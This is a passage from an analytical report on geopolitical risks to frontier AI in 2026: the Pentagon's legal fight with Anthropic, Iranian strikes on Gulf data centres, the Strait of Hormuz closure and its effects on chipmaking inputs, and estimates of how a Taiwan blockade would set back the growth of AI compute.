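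That did not happen. The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower, and the next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the vast majority of them were unaffected. In court, the company gave a far bleaker forecast. It said that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026.

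These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei was describing the letter's legal scope, while the forecast also covered the boycott and the damage to Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic also wanted Amodei's statement to calm its customers and the forecast to persuade a judge that the company was suffering serious harm.

The actual losses were modest, partly because the measures were in full force for only 27 days. In that time more than a dozen agencies and departments began removing Claude, some within hours. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and June, and by then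 it had secured more compute from Amazon and Google. The government cited a rise in Anthropic's valuation, among other things, to argue that the company did not need a permanent injunction. Lin replied that the preliminary injunction had restored the earlier situation, and that there was no evidence Anthropic would avoid the harm if she lifted it.

The dispute also did not visibly slow Anthropic's research. The company announced its Mythos model on 7 April, less than six weeks after Hegseth's post, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was soon using it, according to press reports. Yet the Pentagon's chief technology officer had said in March that the ban stood regardless of the injunction, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

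The Pentagon had used two separate laws to exclude Anthropic, and the challenges to them went to different courts, which reached different conclusions. The D.C. Circuit issued its majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) a month after Lin's ruling.

| | Lin, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
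| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Against the designation, the ban across agencies and the boycott | For excluding Claude from Pentagon systems and contracts |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference, because it is easier to show that "any person" might interfere with a system than that an American company is an adversary. But the judges also disagreed about which facts mattered. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court's 2–1 majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude beforehand, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

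Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned similar rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including with those contractors.

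The reversal is therefore partial, and investors still have to consider the risk. In its October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Other developers have presumably noticed the risk too. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures threatened to discourage open debate about AI's dangers.

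### Threats against staff

Violence by individuals is a separate and smaller risk. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after it received a threat, Wired reported. An attack could kill a leading researcher, and Waldinger's work on German universities suggests that losing a star does far more harm than losing an average colleague. But the departments he studied had about ten scientists each, whereas a frontier effort involves hundreds, so one death would probably not delay a developer by much. Fear could do more damage if it led researchers to leave the field or stop putting their names on their work.

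## What did the Iran war of 2026 do to AI data centres and their supplies?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against neighbouring Gulf states that host American forces. The fighting damaged data centres in the Gulf. It also nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Chipmakers in Asia use gas and helium shipped through the strait.

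So far the war has hurt banks, apps and the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to build far more than it has hurt frontier AI. Amazon permanently lost customers' data in two countries, but no frontier developer is known to have lost a training run. In April, Epoch AI forecast that even a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would not be a major problem for AI. The forecast has held up fairly well, although outsiders can hardly check the parts about gas and helium.

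### The strikes on Amazon

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, called the attacks the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

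According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, the drone strikes damaged Amazon's buildings and disrupted their power. Fire departments then shut off the generators, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage inside. The attacks disrupted about 60 Amazon services. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, listed outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software.

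Amazon's repair estimates kept growing. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quoted the company's estimates of several hours to restore connectivity, and then at least a day for full recovery. By 30 April the estimate was several months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted.

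On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three parts of its UAE region (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, so that region will probably have been out of action for at least ten months.

Amazon had designed both regions to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networking, so a customer who uses two zones can keep running if one fails. This protects well against accidents. If each of three zones had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, two or more would fail in the same year less than once in 3,000 years. In a war, failures are not independent, because the same attacker can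 aim at every zone. Iran hit two of the three UAE zones in one morning.

The zones were also less separate than the design suggests. Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’* identified the two UAE zones that drones hit directly, but in September Amazon was still working on the third zone and on equipment shared by the whole region. In Bahrain, one zone lost power in March and a second failed in April, which took the region completely offline.

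Amazon said most customers had restarted in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. In the exposure formula, the depth of the loss was close to total for parts of Amazon's sites but small for any customer with a copy abroad. RUSI's commentary noted that Amazon's advice to move data out of the conflict area undermines the argument for keeping a country's data inside its borders.

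### Threats, and which of them Iran carried out

Iran soon made clear that it regarded technology companies as targets. In March, the news agency Tasnim published a list of about 30 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Tasnim is close to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that claimed the strikes on Amazon. Euronews' *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* found that most of the sites were listed because of their work on AI or their role in coordinating cloud services, and that one was Nvidia's engineering centre in Tel Aviv.

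Calcalist's *Iran targets American tech centers in Israel* reported that the list also covered offices in Haifa, Herzliya and Beersheba. Microsoft, Google and TikTok had advised their Israeli staff to work remotely after warnings from American officials, even though Israel's civil defence rules were more lenient. So a threat alone can keep people away from a research centre, adding to the absences that reserve duty and closed schools were already causing.

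On 31 March the Guards named 18 companies that they would target from 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April, and told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. "For every assassination, an American company will be destroyed," they wrote, in Quartz's translation. The list included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Intel, as well as two Gulf firms. One of the two was G42, the Abu Dhabi company that leads the UAE's largest AI project.

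The next day the Guards said they had struck Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The Amazon claim is credible because Bahrain's interior ministry had reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack, and Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, cited a Financial Times source who confirmed damage to Amazon's operations. There is much less evidence for the Oracle claim. Amazon was not one of the 18 companies the Guards had threatened, according to the full list in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026), although it had been on Tasnim's list.

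The most direct threat to frontier AI came on 3 April, when a spokesman for Iran's armed forces published a video with satellite imagery of Stargate UAE, the data centre that G42 and American partners are building for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026), he threatened to strike the site if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The two sides agreed a ceasefire five days later. Iran had the location right, or nearly right. In Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Construction was continuing there in September.

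On 21 July, Iran claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain, this one with cruise missiles. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack. Amazon's status page could not show whether the strike had landed, because it had marked the region as disrupted since 1 March (International Business Times, *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain*, 2026). Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, treated the strike as real and cited satellite images of extensive damage. Some of that damage could date from the earlier attacks.

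Goldman counted at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked between them, including one in Iran. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026) reported that American or Israeli forces had hit a data centre in Tehran in March. Both sides have probably attacked data centres, so it is harder to treat such attacks as peculiar to Iranian strategy.

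Iran's motive affects how much danger a training campus is in. The Guards said Amazon was supporting American military operations, and Amazon does hold Pentagon contracts. According to a RUSI commentary, Iran very probably did not know whether the buildings it hit hosted military work, and may also have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies and disrupt daily life. The Conversation (2026) instead attributes the strikes to the buildings being large, fragile and without air defences of their own. If Iran chose them mainly because they were easy to hit, interceptors would help a good deal. If it wanted to frighten investors, a $30 billion campus built for OpenAI would be a better target than anything it has hit so far.

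### What a strike on a training campus would cost

The war did not disrupt frontier training because very little of it happens in the Gulf. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) described the damaged Amazon and Oracle sites as non-AI data centres. Anthropic gets much of its compute from Amazon, yet it announced Mythos a little over five weeks after the first strikes. The effect on the use of AI is less clear. The American military runs Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, and Kahn reported that it was not publicly known whether the strikes had disrupted this work.

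The first phase of Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected start date for the first 200 megawatts. At the average ratio of chips to power in the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, 200 megawatts would hold about 116,000 H100-equivalents and the full gigawatt about 580,000. The newest chips do more computing per watt, so the actual figures could be two or three times higher.

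Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with the number of chips made in a year. If the world's stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents grew 3.3-fold in 2026, as it had in earlier years, factories would add about 39 million, or 3.3 million a month. Losing a full gigawatt of new chips, say 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would equal about two weeks' production.

The developer that owned the chips would lose far more time than that, because other customers have already ordered most of the new ones. A rough way to measure its setback is to ask how long ago it last had as little compute as it has after the strike. If its compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year, then

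setback in years = ln(planned compute ÷ remaining compute) ÷ ln(3.3)

Suppose a developer plans to grow its compute 3.3-fold a year, keeps half of it on one campus, and loses that half. The loss sets it back ln(2) ÷ ln(3.3) = 0.58 years, or seven months. If all its other deliveries arrive on time, a year later it has 2.8 times its original compute instead of 3.3 times, and is less than two months behind. A developer that kept only a tenth of its compute there would start a month behind and be about nine days behind a year later.

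This calculation is optimistic in assuming that the new chips would have a building with power and cooling ready for them. Developers do not keep spare ones. Amazon had not restored its damaged regions after six months, and Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts will have taken more than a year to build. If the replacement chips had to wait for a new site, the setback would grow beyond seven months before it began to shrink. Renting from other companies would help, although an Amazon partner told Haranas that compute is already scarce.

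In other respects the calculation is pessimistic. A strike on cooling equipment can shut a campus down without destroying any chips, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times in a remark quoted by Kahn. The owner could then repair the cooling or ship the chips elsewhere, provided that fire and water had not reached them. The training run would mostly survive too. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they would lose only the work since the last copy, as long as that copy was outside the region. That condition mattered a great deal to Amazon's customers in September.

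For the biggest companies, money would probably be the easiest part of the loss to replace. The 1-gigawatt cluster costs $30 billion, about 14% of the $220 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026. A smaller cloud company might not survive the same loss and may not be able to insure against it. Goldman reported that insurance for data centres was becoming much more expensive and that some insurers were refusing certain risks.

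### How closed is the Strait of Hormuz?

The war also affected AI by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, the strait carried a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, according to *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026). The April ceasefire did not fully reopen it. An agreement in June renewed the ceasefire, but that broke down too, and Iran resumed attacking ships that it accused of crossing without permission, as Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in August in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*. The United States has blockaded Iranian ports since July.

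The Strait of Hormuz was still disrupted in early December. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) compared traffic with about 138 ships a day before the war and reported 33 strikes on commercial shipping in November.

Ship counts greatly overstate the loss of oil, though, because many tankers now cross with their transponders off and trackers miss them. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that visible tanker traffic in the week to 11 October was 99% below normal. It also gave estimates from two tracking firms. Vortexa put oil flows from Gulf countries other than Iran at 81% of their pre-war level in September, and Kpler put crude exports about 40% below normal in early October. At the start of December, EconoTimes gave an estimate of 10 to 12 million barrels a day, which is 50–60% of Epoch AI's pre-war figure of 20 million.

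These figures cover oil, but chipmaking depends more on gas and helium. Gas tankers are harder to replace than oil tankers, and Qatar has no large pipeline around the strait. A pipeline to Oman can carry only about a fifth of the Gulf's liquefied gas exports.

### Gas, power and helium for chipmakers

Epoch AI published its analysis on 10 April, two days after the ceasefire. Its author, who warned that he was no expert on war or on oil and gas, asked what would happen to AI if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months, which is close to what happened.

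The closure had cut off 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each generate 30–40% of their electricity from gas. But electricity is a small part of the cost of a chip. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption, and paid roughly $3 billion for it, or about 3% of its revenue.

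If TSMC's power price had risen by the full 70%, its power bill would have gone from 3% of revenue to about 5%. Epoch AI cited an estimate that a year-long closure could almost quadruple the European gas price. If TSMC's power bill quadrupled, it would take 12% of revenue, while the company's operating margin is over 50%. The power price would have to rise about eighteenfold to wipe out that margin, and Nvidia, with a gross margin of 70–75%, could pay more for its chips long before then.

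An actual shortage would be more serious than a high price, because a fab can't run without electricity, whatever its profit margin. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to ration other businesses before chipmakers, and thought the United States might supply gas because its own economy depends on the chips. Both expectations are reasonable, but they are guesses about what governments would do. The Taiwanese government said that a major gas-producing country, which it did not name, had promised to meet its needs.

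Although data centres use more electricity than fabs, Epoch AI saw little reason for existing ones to close. It cited an estimate that powering an H100 costs about $1,000 a year in the United States, while renting one out brings in more than $15,000. American sites are also largely insulated because American gas exporters were already running at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not buy more of the gas.

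Unbuilt projects in Europe and Asia are more vulnerable. Epoch AI thought a 10–20% rise in total costs could lead companies to cancel some of them, especially smaller cloud companies with weak finances. Some of that capacity would probably be built in the United States instead.

Fabs use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas, and the Gulf, mainly Qatar, supplies about a third of the world's total. The threat to this supply looked more alarming at first, but chipmaking accounts for only about 24% of demand, by one estimate that Epoch AI quoted. With a third of the supply gone, chipmakers would need a little over a third of the remainder, and they can outbid almost any other buyer. Hospitals with MRI scanners and research laboratories would have more trouble. The difficulty for chipmakers is getting the gas to the right fab in time, which depends on contracts and special containers as well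 as price.

South Korea said it had enough helium to last through June, while SK Hynix and Samsung looked for supplies in the United States. A long stoppage since then would have been hard to hide, given the two companies' share of the world's memory, and Nvidia was still announcing large new installations at the end of November. This suggests that the chipmakers found other suppliers, but the evidence is indirect, and a fab can pay heavily for scarce helium without disclosing it.

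### The Gulf's own AI plans

Epoch AI rated the Gulf itself as the weak point. The table compares its April ratings, which assumed a prolonged war, with what had happened by late 2026.

| Part of the AI supply chain | Risk of disruption, April | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs in Asia | Low | Nvidia still announcing large installations in late November |
| Data centres in the United States | Low | Amazon still planning $220 billion of investment in 2026 |
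| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Medium | Too little evidence to judge |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Medium to high | Amazon lost data permanently; the UAE is redesigning its largest AI project |
| Investment from the Gulf | High | Oil exports down, but well above what ship counts suggest |

The Gulf's AI projects have so far continued since the March strikes. Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported in September that Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, was still planning more than 6 gigawatts and was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* called it misguided to declare the Gulf's ambitions dead, as some observers had after the strikes, because the reasons for building there had not changed.

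Six people told Reuters that UAE officials were revising plans for the 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE. Instead of a single site of 26 square kilometres, the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Stargate UAE, the first phase, would go ahead with extra protection. Officials were also considering interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete, and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would add to the cost or the schedule, so it is unclear whether the war has delayed the Gulf's compute by months or by years.

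Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. The region has about 2% of the world's economic output, and a researcher at GovAI, a think tank on AI policy, had noted that power costs more in the UAE than in the United States. But the planned Saudi and Emirati projects total about 11 gigawatts, more than a third of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. World capacity would have to reach 110 gigawatts for them to make up only 10% of it. If the Gulf finishes most of these projects within a few years, Epoch AI's ceiling was too low, and a future war there would put much more frontier compute at risk.

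Epoch AI thought the war's most important direct effect on AI might be the interruption of Gulf funding. Reported Gulf investments in AI add up to as much as $300 billion, and Dario Amodei wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that Anthropic could raise $100 billion or more in the Middle East. But Epoch put the annual flow at tens of billions of dollars, while total AI investment may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. If the Gulf supplied a hypothetical $50 billion of that $1 trillion, losing all of it would cut the total by 5%.

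Gulf states have probably lost less oil income than Epoch AI feared. A country that sells 20% less oil earns as much as before if the price rises by 25%, and one that sells 40% less needs a rise of 67%. Oil had passed $100 a barrel by the end of March. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also have pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz, while Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain depend on it much more. Gulf governments also have new expenses, such as air defence and refinery repairs, that draw on the same money as their foreign investments.

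Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October, so the war had not closed off that source of funds. The war's effect on Gulf investors will be easier to see once frontier developers publish lists of their largest new shareholders.

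## What would a blockade or invasion of Taiwan do to the supply of AI chips?

The war with Iran made natural gas more expensive for Taiwan, but shipments kept arriving. A Chinese blockade could stop them, and Taiwan stores only enough gas for about 11 days. In *Lights Out?*, Cancian (2025) describes 26 war games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran on such a blockade. His team also calculated that if no ships got through, chipmaking would almost stop in the ninth week.

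AI developers would keep the chips they already have. But if the supply of new AI chips fell by 90% for a year, the world's compute would end that year 63% below its current trend, or about ten months behind. Destroying the fabs would do much more harm, because replacing them would take years.

### From design to server

Most AI accelerators are designed in California, with contributions from places such as Nvidia's networking centres in Israel. A blockade of Taiwan would not directly affect this work. TSMC then makes the processors, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and are made only by ASML, a Dutch company. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at more than 90%. Taiwan's share is slightly lower because TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona.

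High-bandwidth memory comes mostly from South Korea, and the American supplier, Micron, makes much of its own in Taiwan and Japan. South Korean memory also depends on Taiwan, because TSMC makes the base chip for SK Hynix's newest memory stacks and most finished stacks go to Taiwan for packaging. During a blockade, South Korea's memory factories could keep running for a while but would have far fewer places to send their output. A war in Korea would instead leave Taiwan with processors but little memory to package with them.

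CoWoS, TSMC's main advanced packaging process, mounts processors and memory side by side on a thin layer that connects them. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported that TSMC has advanced packaging plants in six parts of Taiwan and that its CoWoS lines have been full since 2024. One of the newest centres is Taibao, in southern Taiwan (Morningstar, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, 2026). TSMC also converted an old display factory to packaging, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) projected that it would handle 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. The conversion suggests that companies can add packaging capacity faster than they can build fabs.

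The last step is to put accelerators into servers. AMD relies on the Taiwanese companies Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec for Helios, its competitor to Nvidia's AI systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Taiwanese companies dominate server assembly, but they also have factories in Mexico and the United States, so their share of the business is larger than the share done in Taiwan. Assembly would probably be the easiest step to move.

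| Step | Where it mostly happens | Capacity elsewhere in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | California | Does not depend on a site in Taiwan |
| Processors | Taiwan | One Arizona fab, one generation behind the newest AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Micron, partly in Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC's first Arizona plant is under construction |
| Server assembly | Taiwanese companies, in several countries | Mexico and the United States |

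### What the Arizona plants can do alone

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer. The share of chips that work is comparable to that in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. In July 2026 the fab produced some of the first American-made processors for Nvidia's GB300, an accelerator from the generation before Rubin. But TSMC still had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, according to Saleem (2026), *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*.

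If a blockade began tomorrow, TSMC's Arizona plant could make processors for older accelerators but could not package them. Intel packages chips in New Mexico with its own technology. TSMC's customers would surely ask Intel for help, but they would probably have to adapt their designs first.

Rubin uses 3-nanometre processors. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reported that TSMC planned to start moving equipment into its second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. The company aims to make 3-nanometre chips in volume at the second fab in the second half of 2027. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December but has not announced when production will start there.

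TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant was in early construction in April, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). TSMC has also signed a ten-year contract for services from Amkor, an American packaging company.

TSMC puts its full planned investment at $265 billion, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the total at 12 fabs and packaging plants. The City of Phoenix expected Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once the company had built the fabs announced at the time. Construction will continue beyond 2030. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the plants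 will make a meaningful difference soon enough, partly because of labour and water shortages.

AI chips also have to compete with Apple's chips for space in TSMC's Arizona fab. The fab supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each Apple chip measures 100 square millimetres, which is a guess, about 600 would fit on a wafer and Apple would use roughly 170,000 wafers a year. At about 60 per wafer, the same wafers could hold 10 million of the largest AI processors, enough for 5 million GB300-type accelerators with two processors each. Defects would reduce that number.

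Even so, the calculation suggests that in an emergency the US government could get many AI processors made in Arizona by giving them priority over Apple's chips. The processors would be useless without packaging, so for the next few years the opening date of the first packaging plant probably matters more to AI than that of the fifth fab.

### How long Taiwan's electricity would last

Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), a memo from FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. Almost half of its electricity comes from liquefied natural gas and another 30% from coal. Taipei Times (2026) reported in May that Taiwan had about seven weeks of coal and 150 days of oil, compared with only 10 to 11 days of gas earlier in the year. Japan holds about two months of gas. Taiwan's power stations burn very little oil,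 so its oil stocks would do little to maintain the electricity supply.

Cancian's team simulated up to 20 weeks of blockade in weekly steps. Each week the team worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got past the Chinese forces, and how much electricity and industry their cargo could support. In 21 games the team fixed in advance how much force each side would use, and in the other five the players decided. For comparison, the team calculated a "zero baseline" in which nothing reaches Taiwan:

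| Week | Fuel that runs out | Electricity, compared with before the blockade | Chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | About 100% | Normal |
| 3 | Natural gas | 73% | Normal |
| 9 | Coal | 24% | Virtually stops |
| 21 | Oil | 17% | Stopped |

Most other factories have to halve their output in week 3. Chipmakers do better because their raw materials are light enough to arrive by air, and because Cancian's team assumed that the government would protect their electricity for as long as it could. When Taiwan has 40% of its normal electricity, the team assumes a 44% cut in power for chips and electronics. When Taiwan has 20%, electronics factories get 8% of their usual power.

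Under these assumptions, chipmaking depends more on the coal stock than on the gas stock. Taiwan is raising its legal minimum for gas from about 11 days to 14 next year, but the extra three days would keep the fabs running only slightly longer. Coal stocks will help less as Taiwan closes coal-fired power stations. The team also tested a future electricity system with more gas and renewables, less coal and no nuclear power, in which a severe shortage began in week 3 and a near-total shutdown in week 7.

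The team assumed that Taiwan's last nuclear plant was still running, but it closed in May 2025 as they were finishing the study. Without the plant's 6% of production, Taiwan would have about 18% of its normal electricity in week 9, instead of 24%. But the team found that with two more weeks of stored fuel and strict rationing, chip output would not fall by half until week 12.

Domino Theory's *How long Taiwan can keep its lights on* gives a more hopeful estimate by an analyst named Chao. If Taiwan meets its 2027 targets for gas storage and renewable energy, Chao expects it to generate about 90 terawatt-hours in a year of blockade, a third of normal use, and to cut its demand by 70%. But keeping TSMC at full power, about 25 terawatt-hours a year, would take more than a quarter of that electricity. In comments that Fox News reported, the FDD memo's writers described the same dilemma as a choice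 between hospitals and chipmakers.

A real government might make that choice earlier or later than the war games assume, and nobody can calculate the timing in advance. The government would be under pressure to keep homes warm or cool, but its allies would want the chips, and exporting them would help pay for the war.

### Flights, staff and spare parts

Making chips during a blockade requires more than electricity. Cancian's team also assumed that aircraft could carry finished chips out of Taiwan, and that civilian or military aircraft could bring in the hazardous chemicals and gases that fabs need. Civilian airlines would need special waivers for some of this cargo. If China closed the airspace, the supply of finished accelerators could stop on the first day, even with power stations running normally.

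The war games did not model staff shortages. Taiwanese men do compulsory military service and then join the reserve, so a general mobilization would presumably call up many of TSMC's engineers. The government would have good reason to exempt them, as Ukraine does for some technology workers. Israel's call-up took about 10% of the average technology company's staff, but most companies kept working. Absences disrupt a fab more than a software company because engineers have to be on site and many know only one type of machine.

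Foreign engineers who service the machines might leave before a blockade began, on the advice of their embassies or employers. The closest estimate in the war games is for ships' crews. Cancian's team assumed that 50% of Taiwanese sailors but only 10% of foreign ones would stay on Taiwanese-owned ships. Engineers on land would face less danger than sailors crossing a blockade, so more of them might stay, but a similar gap between local and foreign staff is plausible.

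Chipmaking machines can run for a while without outside help because engineers can postpone maintenance and take parts from one machine to repair another. Output would still fall gradually, and these measures would work less well for ASML's most advanced machines, which have no substitute. ASML can reportedly disable those machines remotely, and Kumar writes that the Dutch government ran simulations of an invasion to assess how well this would work.

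### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could impose a quarantine, a milder option than cutting off all shipping. Its coast guard would inspect ships and claim to be enforcing Chinese law, which is not legally an act of war. At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, suggested that China could use an alleged breach of its laws on making or exporting chips as a pretext. It could then, in principle, stop AI accelerators from leaving Taiwan without blocking the island's fuel imports.

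Inspections could do as much damage as an armed blockade. In one war game, the Chinese coast guard and militia boarded ships while Taiwan's forces stayed near its coast, and only 13% of merchant ships got through. In another, Taiwan fought alone against Chinese submarines and mines, and China destroyed 40% of the ships heading for the island. Taiwan's navy could beat the coast guard if the government let it fight.

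American escorts changed the result. In one game with US help, electricity fell to 35% of normal in the worst week but recovered to 100% by the end of the 20 weeks. Under the team's rules, chip output would have fallen by about half or more at the low point. The escort operation lost more than a hundred merchant ships, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Two of the five games in which players could choose how far to escalate ended in general war.

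A blockade would also reduce demand for chips. Cancian cites the research firm Rhodium Group's estimate that even a blockade without lethal force would cost the world $2 trillion in a year, and Bloomberg's estimate that a war involving the United States would cost $10 trillion. Some data-centre projects would lose their financing in the resulting recession, although developers would probably still buy every accelerator they could find.

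An invasion would threaten the fabs themselves. According to Kumar, American officials have considered evacuating TSMC's engineers or sending troops to protect its factories. An article in a US Army journal proposed bombing the factories to keep China from capturing them. China would gain little from capturing a fab if ASML had disabled its machines and the engineers had gone, and the United States would get no chips from it either. Replacing most of Taiwan's capacity would realistically take several years. Cancian reports that building comparable fabs elsewhere could take a decade, but that looks too long now that TSMC has one working in Arizona.

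Missiles or sabotage could also damage a few fabs without an invasion. TSMC is starting production of 2-nanometre chips in five separate fab buildings, which Borecraft says protects the company from an earthquake or contamination at one site. As Amazon found in the UAE, separate buildings offer much less protection from an enemy who can aim at all of them. But even with no spare capacity elsewhere, losing one fab in five would leave four-fifths of the supply.

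### New chips stop, old chips keep working

A blockade of Taiwan would cut the supply of new AI chips but leave in place the installed base, meaning the chips already working in data centres.

Suppose the installed base of AI chips is 1 unit today and normally doubles every year. If the supply of new chips falls by 90%, developers add 0.1 units over the next year instead of 1, and reach 1.1 instead of 2. That is 45% below the trend. At the normal pace they would have reached 1.1 in less than two months, so they end the year about ten months behind.

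The same calculation works for any growth rate. If the base normally multiplies by g in a year and a fraction L of the new supply is lost, then

base after a year = 1 + (1 − L) × (g − 1)

months behind = 12 × ln(g ÷ base after a year) ÷ ln(g)

The installed base has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so developers would normally add 2.3 times the current base in the next year. If 90% of that addition were missing, the base would grow only 1.23-fold.

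| New supply lost over a year | Below trend if the base doubles yearly | Months behind | Below trend at 3.3-fold growth | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 2.3 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 25% | 5.0 | 35% | 4.3 |
| 90% | 45% | 10.3 | 63% | 9.9 |
| 100% | 50% | 12 | 70% | 12 |

Faster growth in compute makes the shortfall much larger but hardly changes the delay in months. If no new chips arrive for a year, the world ends up a year behind where it would have been, whatever the growth rate.

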